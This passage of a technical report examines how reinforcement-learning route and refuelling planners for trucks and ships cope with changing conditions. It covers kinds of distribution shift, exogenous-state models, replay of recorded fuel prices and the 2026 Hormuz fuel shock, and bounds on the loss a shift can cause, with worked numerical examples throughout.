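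Conditions are non-stationary when they change while the planner is in operation. *Small US trucking firms scramble to survive mounting diesel costs* (Anderson, 2026) reports that US diesel reached a record average of $6.53 a gallon in September 2026, and in mid-November was still about 56% above its price before the US–Iran war. Early in the war, the owner of one Minnesota trucking company responded by telling his 16 drivers to slow down to 65 miles per hour. He expected this to add a fifth of a mile per gallon and save $7,000 per truck. A learned planner already in service would have operated under the same rising prices, whether or not it could respond to them.

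One planner can face both kinds of change. The ship policy that Vaidheeswaran and colleagues trained on August winds would meet out-of-distribution conditions if it entered service in January. If ice then closed part of its route in February, in a way the January conditions had not allowed for, it would face a second change during operation. Wibowo and colleagues call this a combined regime and compare each pair of conditions separately, here training with January and January with February. Testing the unchanged policy on January winds would not show how quickly it could adjust to the ice.

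*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) also classifies changes by how they unfold and how easily the planner can observe them. It surveys models that adapt using a record of recent experience, without further training. A permanent road closure makes such a model's old travel times for that road useless, but after a temporary closure they become useful again once the road reopens. A planner that discards its old records too quickly would have to learn the road again.

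### Changes in the data alone

A distribution shift is a change in the process that generates the planner's conditions, not bad luck under the same process. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of obstacles that move one cell at every step under a fixed rule. If the obstacles start to move at random or two cells at a time, the transitions have changed. Similarly, if snow closes a pass on 2% of winter days, one closure is ordinary variation. A rise in that probability to 10% is a shift, although the operator might take weeks to notice it because the average would rise only from two closures in 100 days to ten.

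A change in people's behaviour is a distribution shift only if the rule that produces the behaviour changes. In the evacuation model of Guo and colleagues, poor recommendations make travellers less likely to follow later ones. Compliance may therefore fall during an evacuation, but the coefficients of the rule that determines it stay fixed, so there is no shift.

Learning also changes the data. If a truck policy learns to use a charger north of the city, its later trips will include roads and queues that were not in its earlier data. Wibowo and colleagues do not count this as a shift, because the roads and chargers still work as before. A shift does occur when another company updates its planner and sends more trucks to the same charger, because the first company's transitions change: the same drive now ends in a longer queue. A model that covers both fleets could treat this change as ordinary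 learning.

Gaps in a stored dataset cause more confusion, because researchers who train policies on recorded data often call this problem distribution shift. Suppose a company trains its planner on trips planned by human dispatchers who always avoided a mountain road. The planner may badly underestimate the time this road takes and send trucks over it. Under the definition of Wibowo and colleagues, there is no shift, because the road has not changed since the dispatchers avoided it.

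A truck can arrive late on a mountain road because the road has changed since training or because the dataset had too few records of it. Only the first is a distribution shift, so a planner can perform badly without one. Telling the two apart helps in choosing a repair. Old records of the road would help fill a gap in the dataset, but they would mislead the planner if a landslide has since narrowed the road.

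### Fuel prices, seasons and forecasts

What kind of shift a change in fuel price causes depends on where the price appears in the model. Anderson's figures imply that diesel cost about $3.80 a gallon before the war and $5.94 in mid-November, so the fuel for a trip that burns 100 gallons rose from about $380 to $594. If the planner's state does not include the price, the same trip from the same state now earns a lower reward, which makes the change a reward shift.

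If the state includes the fuel price, the reward rule can always subtract the current price times the gallons burned, so a price rise changes the state but not the rule. The rise is also a distribution shift if the process that generates prices has changed. If daily price changes grow from around 1% to around 5%, the transitions have shifted. If the model draws one price at departure and keeps it for the whole trip, a change in the range of prices it draws is an initial-state shift.

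Including the price makes a good response possible but does not ensure one. A policy trained only on prices between $3 and $4 may respond poorly to $5.94, even if the same price process could occasionally have produced it.

Predictable seasons can look like a distribution shift if the planner's state omits the date. If storms are rare in August and common in January, the weather process seems to change during the year. Adding the date gives one fixed process in which the chance of a storm depends on the time of year. Loussouarn, Nayak and Leung (2026), in *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that a known cycle becomes a stationary Markov decision process when the state includes the current phase and the time elapsed within it. They advise against a clock that counts up from the start, because its values would never recur and the policy could not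 reuse what it had learned in earlier cycles. For a ship, this favours the day of the year over the number of days since launch.

Adding the date to the state would not fix the policy trained only in August, because a January voyage would start in a state that never appeared in training. The change would become an initial-state shift. Even a planner trained on the whole cycle can lose some of its skill if it keeps learning. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of a taxi planner that faces different traffic and demand in the morning rush, at lunchtime and in the evening rush. If it learns only from the current period, it can forget how to handle the others.

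If weather forecasts get better or worse while the weather itself stays the same, that is an observation shift. Germany's weather service updated its forecasting model several times between 2010 and 2023, and *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) identifies three updates, in 2017, 2018 and 2021, that drastically changed the forecasts' systematic errors. Statistical corrections trained on data up to the end of 2015 might therefore work less well after these updates. Similarly, if a ship's policy has learned to add 5 knots to forecast gusts because the forecasts were too low by that amount, an update that removes the error would make the policy overestimate gusts and avoid safe routes.

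A change in weather can also be a shift in the initial state. Wibowo and colleagues classify the weather tests in CARLA, a driving simulator, this way because the weather is part of the scene at the start. They classify lighting that changes during an episode as a transition shift, and a change in the camera's position as an observation shift. A claim that a planner is "robust to weather" could refer to any of these three kinds of shift.

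Some shifts leave the distribution of initial observations unchanged. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left 70% of the time and its camera shows the correct side. After the shift, it starts on the left only 30% of the time and its camera shows a mirror image. The agent still observes "left" 70% of the time, but "left" now always means that it is on the right. The joint distribution of states and observations has changed completely, although the agent cannot detect this until it moves and sees its movements reversed.

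These classifications depend on what researchers include in the state. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) points out that any source of change can be treated as an unobserved part of the state, which turns a changing process into a fixed one. If the state were large enough to include wars, refineries and the climate, every apparent shift would be a state the planner had not encountered before. The definition is therefore precise only once a study has specified its state, observations, actions and reward.

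### How the ranking of methods depends on the change

Wibowo and colleagues tested three learning methods in a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles and one target. The agent saw only the cells around it. Each method trained for 250 episodes, then the researchers made one change and let it keep learning for another 150. DQN (deep Q-network) learns to estimate the value of each action and reuses stored experience. A2C (advantage actor-critic) and PPO instead improve a policy directly from recent experience.

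The initial-state change moved the agent's start from the bottom of the grid to the right-hand side. The observation change displaced its view by one cell in each direction, and the implementation change rounded the scores it used to choose actions. The transition change set the obstacles moving. The reward change raised the penalty for each move from 0.0001 to 0.1, and cut both the penalty for hitting an obstacle and the reward for reaching the target from 10 to 1. The table gives the average percentage of episodes in which the agent succeeded, over five runs:

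| Condition | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 50 episodes before the change | 95.8 | 81.3 | 73.3 |
| After initial-state change | 55.3 | 72.4 | 59.3 |
| After observation change | 44.0 | 55.6 | 75.6 |
| After implementation change | 86.7 | 82.0 | 80.7 |
| After transition change | 80.4 | 58.5 | 45.8 |
| After reward change | 74.7 | 62.6 | 67.9 |

DQN did best when the obstacles started to move and worst when the view shifted, while PPO did the reverse. A2C led after the change of starting side. The paper's shift adaptation score, which also accounts for recovery, puts a different algorithm first only for the implementation change, where PPO leads.

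PPO was still improving when the observation change came, so its small rise afterwards does not mean that the faulty observations helped. All three methods did worse under every change than without one. The experiment is good evidence that a ranking can reverse, but its results varied widely between runs and it tested only one strength of each change, so it is a poor basis for choosing DQN for a real road network.

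Performance can vary widely between changes to the same component. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed published CARLA results for policies that drive from camera images, using approximate training scores read from graphs. One method, SVEA, scored about 90 in training, 98 in the easiest new weather, 22 in the hardest weather and 3.3 on new road layouts. All three test conditions change the initial state, so it would be too broad to call a policy "robust to initial-state shifts" if it had passed only the easiest one.

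Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much larger comparison of simulated robots and vehicles. A method trained on randomised physics did best when the dynamics changed and when actions took effect late. One trained against corrupted observations did best when observations were corrupted and when actions were corrupted. The kind of shift a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did best. When several shifts occurred together, the best method trained by interaction and the best method trained on stored data each fell below half of their normal score.

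Published tests cover some components more than others. Wibowo and colleagues classified the experiments in 11 studies, most of them on mazes, pendulums, simulated robots and games. Seven changed the initial state, seven changed the transitions (three changed both), and one changed the reward as well as the transitions. None changed the observation mechanism or the policy implementation. The studies were chosen as examples, so they do not show that tests of those two components are rare across the field. The count for observations is zero partly because the classification treats a new background or colour as part of the initial scene.

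### When the cause is unknown

In practice, several shifts can occur at once, and they are rarely labelled by type. Ship & Bunker's *Hapag-Lloyd's Bunker Consumption Down 3.8% in First Nine Months* (2026) reports that Hapag-Lloyd attributed its higher operating costs mainly to the conflict in the Middle East, rerouting, longer transit times, port disruption and higher fuel prices. For a ship planner whose state includes neither the disruption nor the fuel price, longer voyages and port delays would be transition shifts, and higher fuel prices would be a reward shift. A planner that received only the total cost of each voyage could not distinguish the two, so when fuel prices rose it might learn to avoid a route that was still fast instead of reducing speed.

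Wibowo and colleagues say that their taxonomy cannot identify an unknown cause from its effects. It can still guide what an operator records. If the same drive at the same hour takes longer than it used to, the transitions have probably changed. If the drive takes the same time and fuel but costs more, the reward has probably changed. Checking the observations requires an independent measurement, such as a manual count of the trucks at a charger.

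*Factored Adaptation for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a formal version of this comparison. Transitions are stationary if the date adds no information about the next state once the previous state and action are known. The same test works for the reward. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the parts of the state affected by a hidden change can be identified from data, as can whether the reward has changed. One assumption is that the hidden factors vary smoothly with time, which suits gradual engine wear better than a sudden road closure.

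No method can detect a change that does not affect the planner's data. For example, Guo and colleagues note that when the recommended route is also the traveller's default, taking it does not show whether the traveller meant to follow the advice. Only a recommendation that differs from the default gives evidence about compliance.

Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, study the same difficulty in machines with a failed part that the current task never uses. Such a machine produces the same data as a healthy one, however long it runs, and only a deliberate test of that part can reveal the fault. For a truck fleet, the equivalent is a weight limit on a bridge that its usual routes avoid. The limit has no effect until the main road closes and the planner sends trucks to the bridge. To learn of the limit sooner, the operator must send a truck that way or get the information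 from someone else.

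## Weather, traffic and fuel prices as outside processes

A process is exogenous if it affects the planner but does not respond to the planner's actions. Snow on a mountain pass is exogenous because it falls whether or not a truck is there, and so is a fuel price that one ship is too small to move. A weather station can record the snow even if no truck takes the pass, whereas a bridge's weight limit stays hidden until a truck goes there. Anyone can later use the snow record to work out how a different route would have gone, and fuel price records can be used in the same way.

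### Splitting the state in two

An exogenous MDP divides the state s into two parts. The controlled part, x, holds what the planner's actions can change, such as a ship's position and the fuel in its tank. The outside part, ξ (the Greek letter xi), holds what they cannot change, such as the wind and the fuel price. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, give each part its own transition:

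ξ′ ~ P(ξ′ | ξ)

x′ = f(x, a, ξ′)

The next outside state is random and depends only on the current outside state. The current controlled state, the action and the new outside state together determine the next controlled state. The reward is also a deterministic function, r(x, a, ξ), of the controlled state x, the action a and the outside state ξ. The model's central assumption is that the action affects the next controlled state but not the next outside state.

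Suppose a ship has 300 tonnes of fuel, buys 100 more, and burns 200 tonnes on the next leg in calm weather or 240 against a headwind. It arrives with 200 tonnes or 160, and the planner can calculate which once it knows the wind. The planner needs to know the transition rule f and the reward r in advance, but can learn the outside process's probabilities P from records. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) allows the controlled part to be random too, as long as the planner knows its probabilities.

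It is easy to misclassify a queue as part of the outside state. In a lift simulation by Maran and colleagues, the passengers who arrive at each floor belong to the outside state, but the number waiting belongs to the controlled state because the lift takes people away. Similarly, the arrival of other companies' trucks at a charging station can be an outside process, but the length of the queue is not.

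### Replaying a recorded history

Suppose a ship sails four legs that each burn 200 tonnes. It starts with an empty tank that holds 500 tonnes, and every refuelling stop costs a fixed $5,000 on top of the fuel. On one recorded voyage, the prices at the four ports were $700, $600, $800 and $750 a tonne. Those four numbers are enough to score three different policies, none of which buys more than the rest of the voyage needs:

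| Policy | Tonnes bought at ports 1 to 4 | Fuel | Total with stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy enough for the next leg at every port | 200, 200, 200, 200 | $570,000 | $590,000 |
| Fill up only when the tank cannot cover the next leg | 500, 0, 300, 0 | $590,000 | $600,000 |
| Fill up if the price is below $650, otherwise buy only what the next leg needs | 200, 500, 0, 100 | $515,000 | $530,000 |

The ship may not have followed any of these policies on the actual voyage, but its purchases did not move the prices, so any other policy would have faced the same four prices. In a general MDP, other policies cannot be evaluated this way, because a log of one policy's actions does not show where other actions would have led.

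A policy's total on one fixed history is its hindsight value:

V^π(s; ξ₁, …, ξ_T) = r(x₁, a₁, ξ₁) + … + r(x_T, a_T, ξ_T)

Once the history is fixed, nothing in this sum is random. Its expected value over all possible histories is the policy's expected return. The sampling error of an average over N independent histories is proportional to 1/√N, so 100 histories give about a tenth of the error of one.

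A single history is a poor basis for choosing a policy. The third policy wins above because the price at port 2 happened to be under its $650 threshold. If that price had been $660, the policy would have bought 200 tonnes at every port and paid $602,000, more than the second policy's $600,000. Anyone who tries many thresholds on a few old voyages will find one that does well on them by luck, so the final score should come from histories that weren't used to choose the policy.

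The record must also cover the conditions the new policy would meet. A ship's log gives the wind only along the track it sailed, so simulating another track requires a weather archive for the whole area. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues at Amazon, 2025) trains stock-ordering policies on past demand and treats only uncensored demand as exogenous. Sales figures are censored because they omit customers who wanted a product that had run out. A company's fuel receipts similarly omit prices at stations where its drivers did not stop.

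### Hiding the future from the planner

The person running the replay has the whole history, but the policy must receive only the part that would have been available at the time. Maggiar and colleagues ensure this by including only past observations in the state.

Suppose a ship needs 100 tonnes of fuel and can buy it now at $600 a tonne or at the next port, where the price will be $500 or $800 with equal probability. Buying now costs $60,000. Waiting costs $50,000 or $80,000, which averages $65,000, so buying now is the better policy. A planner that could read the next price in the record would wait when it was $500 and buy now when it was $800, for an average of $55,000. No captain could match that average, because a captain has to decide before knowing the next port's price.

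Averaging the hindsight values of one fixed policy gives the right answer, here $65,000 for always waiting. Picking the best action separately for each history and then averaging gives $55,000, which is too good to be true. In terms of rewards,

E[max over actions] ≥ max over actions of E[reward].

The $55,000 is still useful as a limit that no policy can beat on average.

Leaks of future information can be hard to spot. A monthly average fuel price, used as an input on the 10th of the month, includes prices from the following three weeks. A ship policy that will use forecasts in operation should be trained on the forecasts that were available on the day, because using the weather that actually followed amounts to giving it a perfect forecast.

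### How much faster planners learn

A reinforcement learner normally has to explore, which means taking actions that look worse to find out what they lead to. Liang and colleagues prove that exploration is unnecessary in an exogenous MDP, because the planner observes the weather or prices whatever it does and can calculate the reward that every other action would have produced.

One method would be to replay every possible policy and keep the best, but there are far too many. Their small test problem has five controlled states, five outside states, three actions and five steps, which already makes 3¹²⁵, or about 4 × 10⁵⁹, policies. They instead count how often each outside state follows each other one, treat these frequencies as the true probabilities, compute the best policy for them, and repeat after every episode. Over K episodes of H steps, the total regret against the best policy grows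 no faster than

H² × |Ξ| × √K,

apart from logarithmic factors, where |Ξ| is the number of outside states. Average regret per episode therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. The number of fuel levels or possible purchases does not appear in the formula.

Over 250 episodes of the small problem, this method had lower regret than a version that deliberately explored. A related method also beat its exploring counterpart in a storage problem, where the planner buys and sells a stored good at random prices.

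Maran and colleagues tested the idea on a taxi in a five-by-five grid. At every step, traffic blocks each of three central cells with probability 0.3, and the taxi observes which ones are blocked. It earns 20 points for each correct delivery, loses 10 for an invalid pick-up or drop-off and 1 for any other step, and makes as many deliveries as it can in 200 steps. The method that used the split reached the best policy within a few episodes, while a standard method that learned the whole transition model needed thousands.

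The theory predicts a gap of about this size. The taxi has 25 positions, the passenger 5 and the destination 4, so there are 500 controlled states with 6 actions each. The regret bound for the standard method contains an extra factor of √(500 × 6), or about 55, so the method needs roughly 3,000 times as many episodes for the same guarantee.

But much of that gain comes from information that the standard method did not have. The faster method was given the rules for how the taxi moves and had to learn only the traffic, while the standard method had to learn the grid as well. Liang and colleagues show that if f or r is unknown, then for any method that never explores there are problems on which its regret grows in proportion to K, so it keeps losing about the same amount in every episode.

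The number of outside states also limits the gain. Three cells that can each be open or blocked have 8 combinations, but 20 roads have more than a million. Maran and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method's regret grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of outside states. A road planner therefore needs further structure, such as roads being blocked independently of each other.

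The blocking probability stayed at 0.3 throughout, so the taxi test measures how fast a planner learns, not how well it adapts to a shift. The split could still make recovery from a shift easier. If the probability rose to 0.6, only P would change, so the planner could re-estimate P from new traffic records and recompute its policy without relearning how to drive, provided it gave less weight to the old records.

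### Ship refuelling under random prices

Refuelling a ship, or bunkering, fits the exogenous MDP well because fuel in the tank follows simple arithmetic while the price is random. Liu, Liu and Jusup (2024), in *Monte Carlo Planning for Stochastic Control on Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study a ship with a fixed route, seven ports of call and a tank of 50 units. The ship starts empty. At each port it learns the price P and chooses a quantity q, which costs

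P × q + B if it buys any fuel, and nothing otherwise.

B is the fixed cost of refuelling. If the ship arrives with x units of fuel, takes on q and burns c on the next leg, it reaches the next port with x + q − c. The sum x + q can be at most 50, and it must be at least c so that the ship doesn't run out at sea.

The fixed cost favours fewer, larger purchases. In the four-port example, raising it from $5,000 to $20,000 increases the cost of buying at every port to $650,000 and the cost of stopping twice to $630,000, so stopping twice becomes cheaper.

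Liu and colleagues assume that prices follow geometric Brownian motion, a standard model in finance:

P_next = P × exp((μ − σ²/2)Δt + σ√Δt × Z)

Z is a new draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The volatility σ sets how widely prices vary, the drift μ sets how fast the average price rises, and Δt is the time between ports. The model makes percentage changes random, so the same draw moves a price of 1,000 ten times as far as a price of 100.

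The planner receives the price model and does not learn from experience. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries sequences of purchases against simulated prices and runs more simulations of those that look promising.

The first is to consider only the largest and smallest allowed purchase at each port. Liu and colleagues prove that one of these is always best if the reward is proportional to the quantity and their other assumptions hold. With seven ports, this leaves 2⁷ = 128 sequences of choices instead of infinitely many. On a real voyage, however, the best purchase can lie between the two. Suppose three legs each burn 200 tonnes, the tank holds 500 and the prices per tonne are known to be $600, $800 and $500. The cheapest plan buys 400 tonnes at the first port and 200 at the third, for $340,000 before fixed costs. Filling the tank at the first port raises the total to $350,000, and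 buying the minimum there raises it to at least $380,000. The fixed cost B also violates the assumption that the reward is proportional to the quantity.

The second uses hindsight values to correct bad estimates. When the search reaches a new situation, it makes a first estimate of the cost by finishing the voyage with random purchases, and this estimate can be far off. The true cost of the best policy lies between the cost with perfect hindsight and the cost of a plan based on average prices, so the planner moves any estimate outside this range to the nearer end. In the earlier example with one uncertain price, the range is $55,000 to $60,000, so a random trial that waited and paid $80,000 would count as $60,000.

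With the same number of simulations, the corrected search found cheaper refuelling plans than ordinary tree search. It also beat stochastic programming, which optimises purchases over a list of possible price paths. Liu and colleagues show the costs in charts but do not give a percentage saving. All six of their price settings have a positive drift, so prices rise on average and buying early tends to save money. The planner also used the correct price model, so the results do not show how well it would perform with a wrong one.

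In the master's thesis *Smart refueling decisions using a reinforcement learning approach*, Kruit (2024) trained a refueling planner for trucks on forecast diesel prices for 21 fixed routes of the transport company Nijhof-Wassink. Its costs were 0.3% above the optimum for known prices, 3% below those of a hand-written rule and 11% below those of the drivers' past decisions. If these percentages apply to the same trips, the hand-written rule alone would have saved about 8% compared with the drivers' decisions, so most of the gain would have come from planning the stops at all. The learned planner performed worse on larger problems.

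### When the planner changes the traffic

Suppose 2,000 vehicles must cross a city each morning. One road takes 20 minutes plus 1 minute for every 100 vehicles on it, and another always takes 30. On a morning when 200 vehicles used the first road, the logged time was 22 minutes. A planner that treats this time as an outside condition, unaffected by its own routing, will send all 2,000 vehicles down the first road, and the trip will take 40 minutes.

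| Vehicles on the first road | Minutes on the first road | Average over all 2,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 22 | 29.2 |
| 500 | 25 | 28.75 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 30 |
| 2,000 | 40 | 40 |

The replay predicts a travel time of 22 minutes, but the drivers take 40, even though the log was accurate and neither road has changed. Retraining on the new log does not help. That log shows 40 minutes on the first road, so the planner sends everyone to the second. The travel time on the empty first road then drops to 20 minutes, and that road looks best again. Sending 500 vehicles to the first road would give the lowest average travel time, but the planner cannot choose this split if it gives every vehicle the same advice.

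The traffic log is adequate for planning one truck's route, because a single extra vehicle adds only 0.6 seconds to the trip. A fleet of 20 adds 12 seconds. Traffic can therefore be exogenous for a small haulier but not for a navigation app used by half the city, even on the same road and with the same data.

The closest parallel in these studies comes from finance. Maran and colleagues also tested their method on a trader who sells 100 shares over a day, assuming the trader is too small to move the market price. For larger trades, they cite a 2001 result by Almgren and Chriss, in which the price process stays exogenous and the trader's effect on the price enters the reward as an extra cost.

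A road planner could do something similar by treating only other people's vehicles as the outside process and calculating the travel time from those vehicles plus its own. It would need to know how much each vehicle slows the road. It cannot learn this from a single morning when the trip took 22 minutes, because a road that always takes 22 minutes would produce the same log. The planner needs data from mornings with different numbers of vehicles. If these do not occur naturally, the planner has to explore, which means someone has to vary its advice on purpose.

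### The 2026 Hormuz shock and missing fuel

In 2026 the US–Iran war closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Persian Gulf, to much of its usual traffic. A recorded history can lack a shock like this. News coverage describes how shipowners and fuel buyers responded, but not a test of any learned planner.

Part of the shock was a large change in familiar numbers, such as the 49% rise in Maersk's average fuel price. Brent crude, the international benchmark, was still at $96.30 a barrel on 2 December, according to Ship & Bunker's *Oil Gains As Iran Sabre-Rattling Intensifies But Hormuz Flows Remain Intact* (2026), although Gulf shipping had largely recovered by then. Daniel Gymer and David Martin of the International Energy Agency argue in *The soaring cost of shipping is lifting the price of oil* that freight costs rose enough to make oil more expensive for consumers.

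Other figures had not been tracked in earlier years. The cost of chartering a very large tanker from the Gulf of Oman, just outside the Strait of Hormuz, to China peaked on 8 October. FleetLeaks' *VLCC Hormuz transit premium reaches record high despite rate* (2026) notes that this was a record only since March, when analysts first assessed the route, so a replay of earlier years would contain no price for it.

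Relationships between prices changed too. Between 8 October and 20 November, the rate from inside the Gulf to China fell 22%, while the rate from West Africa to China fell 60%. The Gulf rate therefore almost doubled relative to the West African rate in six weeks. Crude oil supply also became a poor guide to ship fuel prices. In mid-October, gCaptain's *Ship-Fuel Crunch to Persist Despite More Oil, Vitol Says* (2026) reported that more crude was leaving through the strait, but production of a heavy ship fuel had not risen to match, and the price of that fuel had soared.

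Missing supply is the hardest change for a price record to represent. The ship can still buy fuel at a high price, but if there is no fuel, that action is unavailable. In the four-port voyage, doubling the price at port 2 to $1,200 raises the cost of the first and third policies to $710,000, but the ship still finishes under both. If port 2 has no fuel, the ship arrives there with an empty tank under either policy and cannot leave, even though one of them was the cheapest on the recorded prices. Under the second policy, which was the most expensive on those prices, the ship fills up at port 1, passes through port 2 with 300 tonnes and completes the voyage for the same $600,000 as before.

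Liu and colleagues assume that every port has fuel and that nothing disrupts the service, so their model cannot represent a fuel shortage or a disruption. To handle these cases, a planner would need fuel availability in its outside state, waiting and diverting among its actions, and the cost of a delay in its reward. It would also need records of failed attempts to buy fuel, which a list of completed sales omits.

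Buyers in 2026 treated price and supply as separate problems. Frederik Guttormsen of the tanker operator Stolt-Nielsen said that "the risk is now as much about prompt supply as about price", in gCaptain's *Ship Fuel Market Fragments as Middle East Conflict Hits Trade* (2026). In Chandran's (2026) interview, *Peninsula's Base Case Is Continued Hormuz Disruption, With HSFO Tight Into Asia*, the fuel supplier's head of physical sales advised buyers to secure fuel three to six months ahead without fixing the whole price at once. A planner that decides how much to buy only on arrival cannot do this.

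Reducing the risk of paying a bad price can increase the risk of running short of fuel. According to the October report on the fragmented market, ships are refuelling more often and in smaller amounts to avoid committing too much money at one port's price. This limits the damage from a bad price, but it adds fixed costs and leaves less fuel in the tank if the next port has none.

The same report shows the two-road problem at sea. Ships that diverted around Africa needed fuel at ports such as Port Louis in Mauritius, and the shift in demand helped push prices up. Each ship could reasonably treat those prices as an outside process, but a planner could not if it sent hundreds of ships to Port Louis because the recorded price there was low.

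The number of attacks also depends on traffic. Bunker Index's *IMO chief urges states to enforce safety rules in Strait of Hormuz* reports more than 130 verified attacks on commercial vessels since February, with at least 25 seafarers killed. A month with few attacks may have been safe, or may have had few ships to attack, so a planner needs the number of transits to estimate the risk of another transit. The number of transits was also disputed at times. On 30 September, Ship & Bunker's *Oil Steady As "Gradual" Gulf Transit Improvement Forecasts Clash With News* reported that forecasts of a gradual improvement in Gulf traffic conflicted with news of a 98% recovery.

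Liu and colleagues suggest that designing stress scenarios for prices may be the best option in turbulent periods. After Hormuz, such scenarios would also have to include ports without fuel, closed routes and many ships diverting to the same place at once.

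## Measuring a shift and the loss it causes

How far conditions have moved and how much worse a planner does as a result are separate quantities, and one can be large while the other is zero. In the earlier two-route example, route A (10 hours at $40 each, plus 300 litres of fuel) costs less than route B until fuel reaches about $1.33 a litre. Suppose a planner takes route A whatever the price:

| Change in fuel price per litre | Cost of A before and after | Best route after the change | Loss from staying on A |
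|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 to $1.30 | $550, $790 | A | $0 |
| $1.32 to $1.35 | $796, $805 | B | $1 |
| $1.32 to $2.00 | $796, $1,000 | B | $40 |

In the first row, the price rises by 160%, but no other choice would have saved money. In the second, the price rises by about 2% and the best route changes, but the planner's mistake costs only a dollar. The size of the price change and how often the best route changes are therefore both poor measures of loss.

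### Distances between distributions

Most conditions vary from day to day, so measuring a shift means comparing two probability distributions. Suppose a road takes 30 minutes on most days and 40 on the rest, and then has either a mild winter or a harsh one:

| Travel time | Normal | Mild winter | Harsh winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| 40 minutes | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| 90 minutes | 0% | 0% | 20% |

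Total variation is half the sum of the differences in probability:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Total variation runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Both winters are 0.2 from normal, because each moves 20% of the probability to other outcomes. It does not depend on how far the probability moves, so an extra ten minutes counts as much as an extra hour.

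Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly the old probabilities p predict outcomes that now follow q:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

For the mild winter this is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1), or about 0.15. For the harsh winter it is infinite, because the old distribution assigned zero probability to a 90-minute trip. An infinite value is a useful warning that the old records contain nothing like the new days, but the value would also be infinite if the new trips took 41 minutes instead of 90. Swapping p and q changes the values to about 0.12 for the mild winter and 0.23 for the harsh one.

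Wasserstein distance does account for how far the probability moves. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the probability moved times the distance it travels. The mild winter moves 0.2 of the probability by 10 minutes, for a distance of 2 minutes, and the harsh winter moves 0.2 by 60 minutes, for a distance of 12. A driver would also say the harsh winter was the bigger change. The drawback is that if the distance covers travel time, wind and fuel price together, someone has to choose how many minutes count as much as one knot or one dollar.

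None of the three distances predicts the losses in the fuel example. Each row replaces one certain price with another, so total variation is always 1 and KL divergence is always infinite. The Wasserstein distances are 80 cents, 3 cents and 68 cents, but the 80-cent shift causes no loss.

Distances calculated from records also reflect chance. Two ten-day records of the normal road will contain different numbers of slow days about 69% of the time. The total variation between them is then at least 0.1, even though the road has not changed.

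### The simulation lemma

A mathematical result called the simulation lemma links the two quantities. It limits how much a fixed policy's value, meaning its expected return from a given state, can change when the rewards and transitions change. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the first proof to Kearns and Singh in 2002. The version in Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, assumes that every reward lies between 0 and 1:

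|V_new − V_old| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

Here γ is the discount factor, ε_R is the largest change in expected reward in any state, and ε_T is the largest change in the next-state probabilities from any state. The change in probabilities is an L1 distance, Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|, which is twice the total variation distance.

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that count. The reward term grows in proportion to this horizon, while the transition term grows with its square because one different transition can affect every later reward.

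The bound can be very loose. Take a discount factor of 0.99, unchanged rewards and an L1 difference of 0.02, so that 1% of the probability has moved. The bound is

0.99 × 0.02 / (2 × 0.01²) = 99.

The highest possible value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the lemma guarantees only that the policy will lose at most 99% of that value.

Lobel and Parr trace the looseness to the way the usual proof adds up errors. It counts a fresh 1% of misplaced probability at every step, which comes to 200% after 200 steps. In fact, the old and new processes still share at least 0.99 of their probability after one step, 0.99² after two, and 0.99ᵗ after t. Using this overlap instead, they prove

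|V_new − V_old| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)),

which gives 49.7 for the same numbers. No better general bound exists, because some pairs of processes reach it. Suppose a truck earns 1 point at every step, and a change in conditions gives it a 1% chance per step of breaking down for good. Its value falls from 100 to about 50.3.

If a mechanic always gets the truck running again after one lost step, the planner loses only about 1 point from the same 1% chance of a breakdown. The L1 difference is 0.02 in both cases, but the loss is about 50 times larger when the breakdown is permanent. A planner's loss depends on whether it can recover from the new outcomes, which the distance between the distributions does not measure.

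The bounds are more useful for shorter trips. For 20 decisions without discounting, the old bound is 1.9 points out of 20 and the new one is about 1.8. For 300 decisions, the old bound is 448.5 points, which exceeds the maximum possible loss of 300, while the new one is about 205.

Two further problems limit the lemma's use in practice. It depends on the largest change in any state, so closing one road that no truck uses can raise ε_T to its maximum of 2. A second version in the survey uses the average error over the recorded data, but it adds a term for how far the policy departs from the one that collected the data. The lemma also covers only one fixed policy. To compare a policy that was optimal under the old conditions with the best one for the new conditions, Lobel and Parr double the bound, which brings it back to about 99.5 out of 100. An operator who wants to know the loss will usually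 have to measure it.

### Four measures of loss

Suppose a haulier tests three planners on clear days and on snowy days. The best possible policy averages 10 hours per trip in clear weather and 12 in snow. All figures are in hours unless marked:

| Planner | Clear | Snow | Performance gap | Regret in snow | Optimality gap in snow | Average of worst 5% in snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 15.5 | 15.7 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 31% | 17 |
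| Quick | 10.2 | 12.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 5% | 22 |
| Careful | 11.0 | 13.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 8% | 15 |

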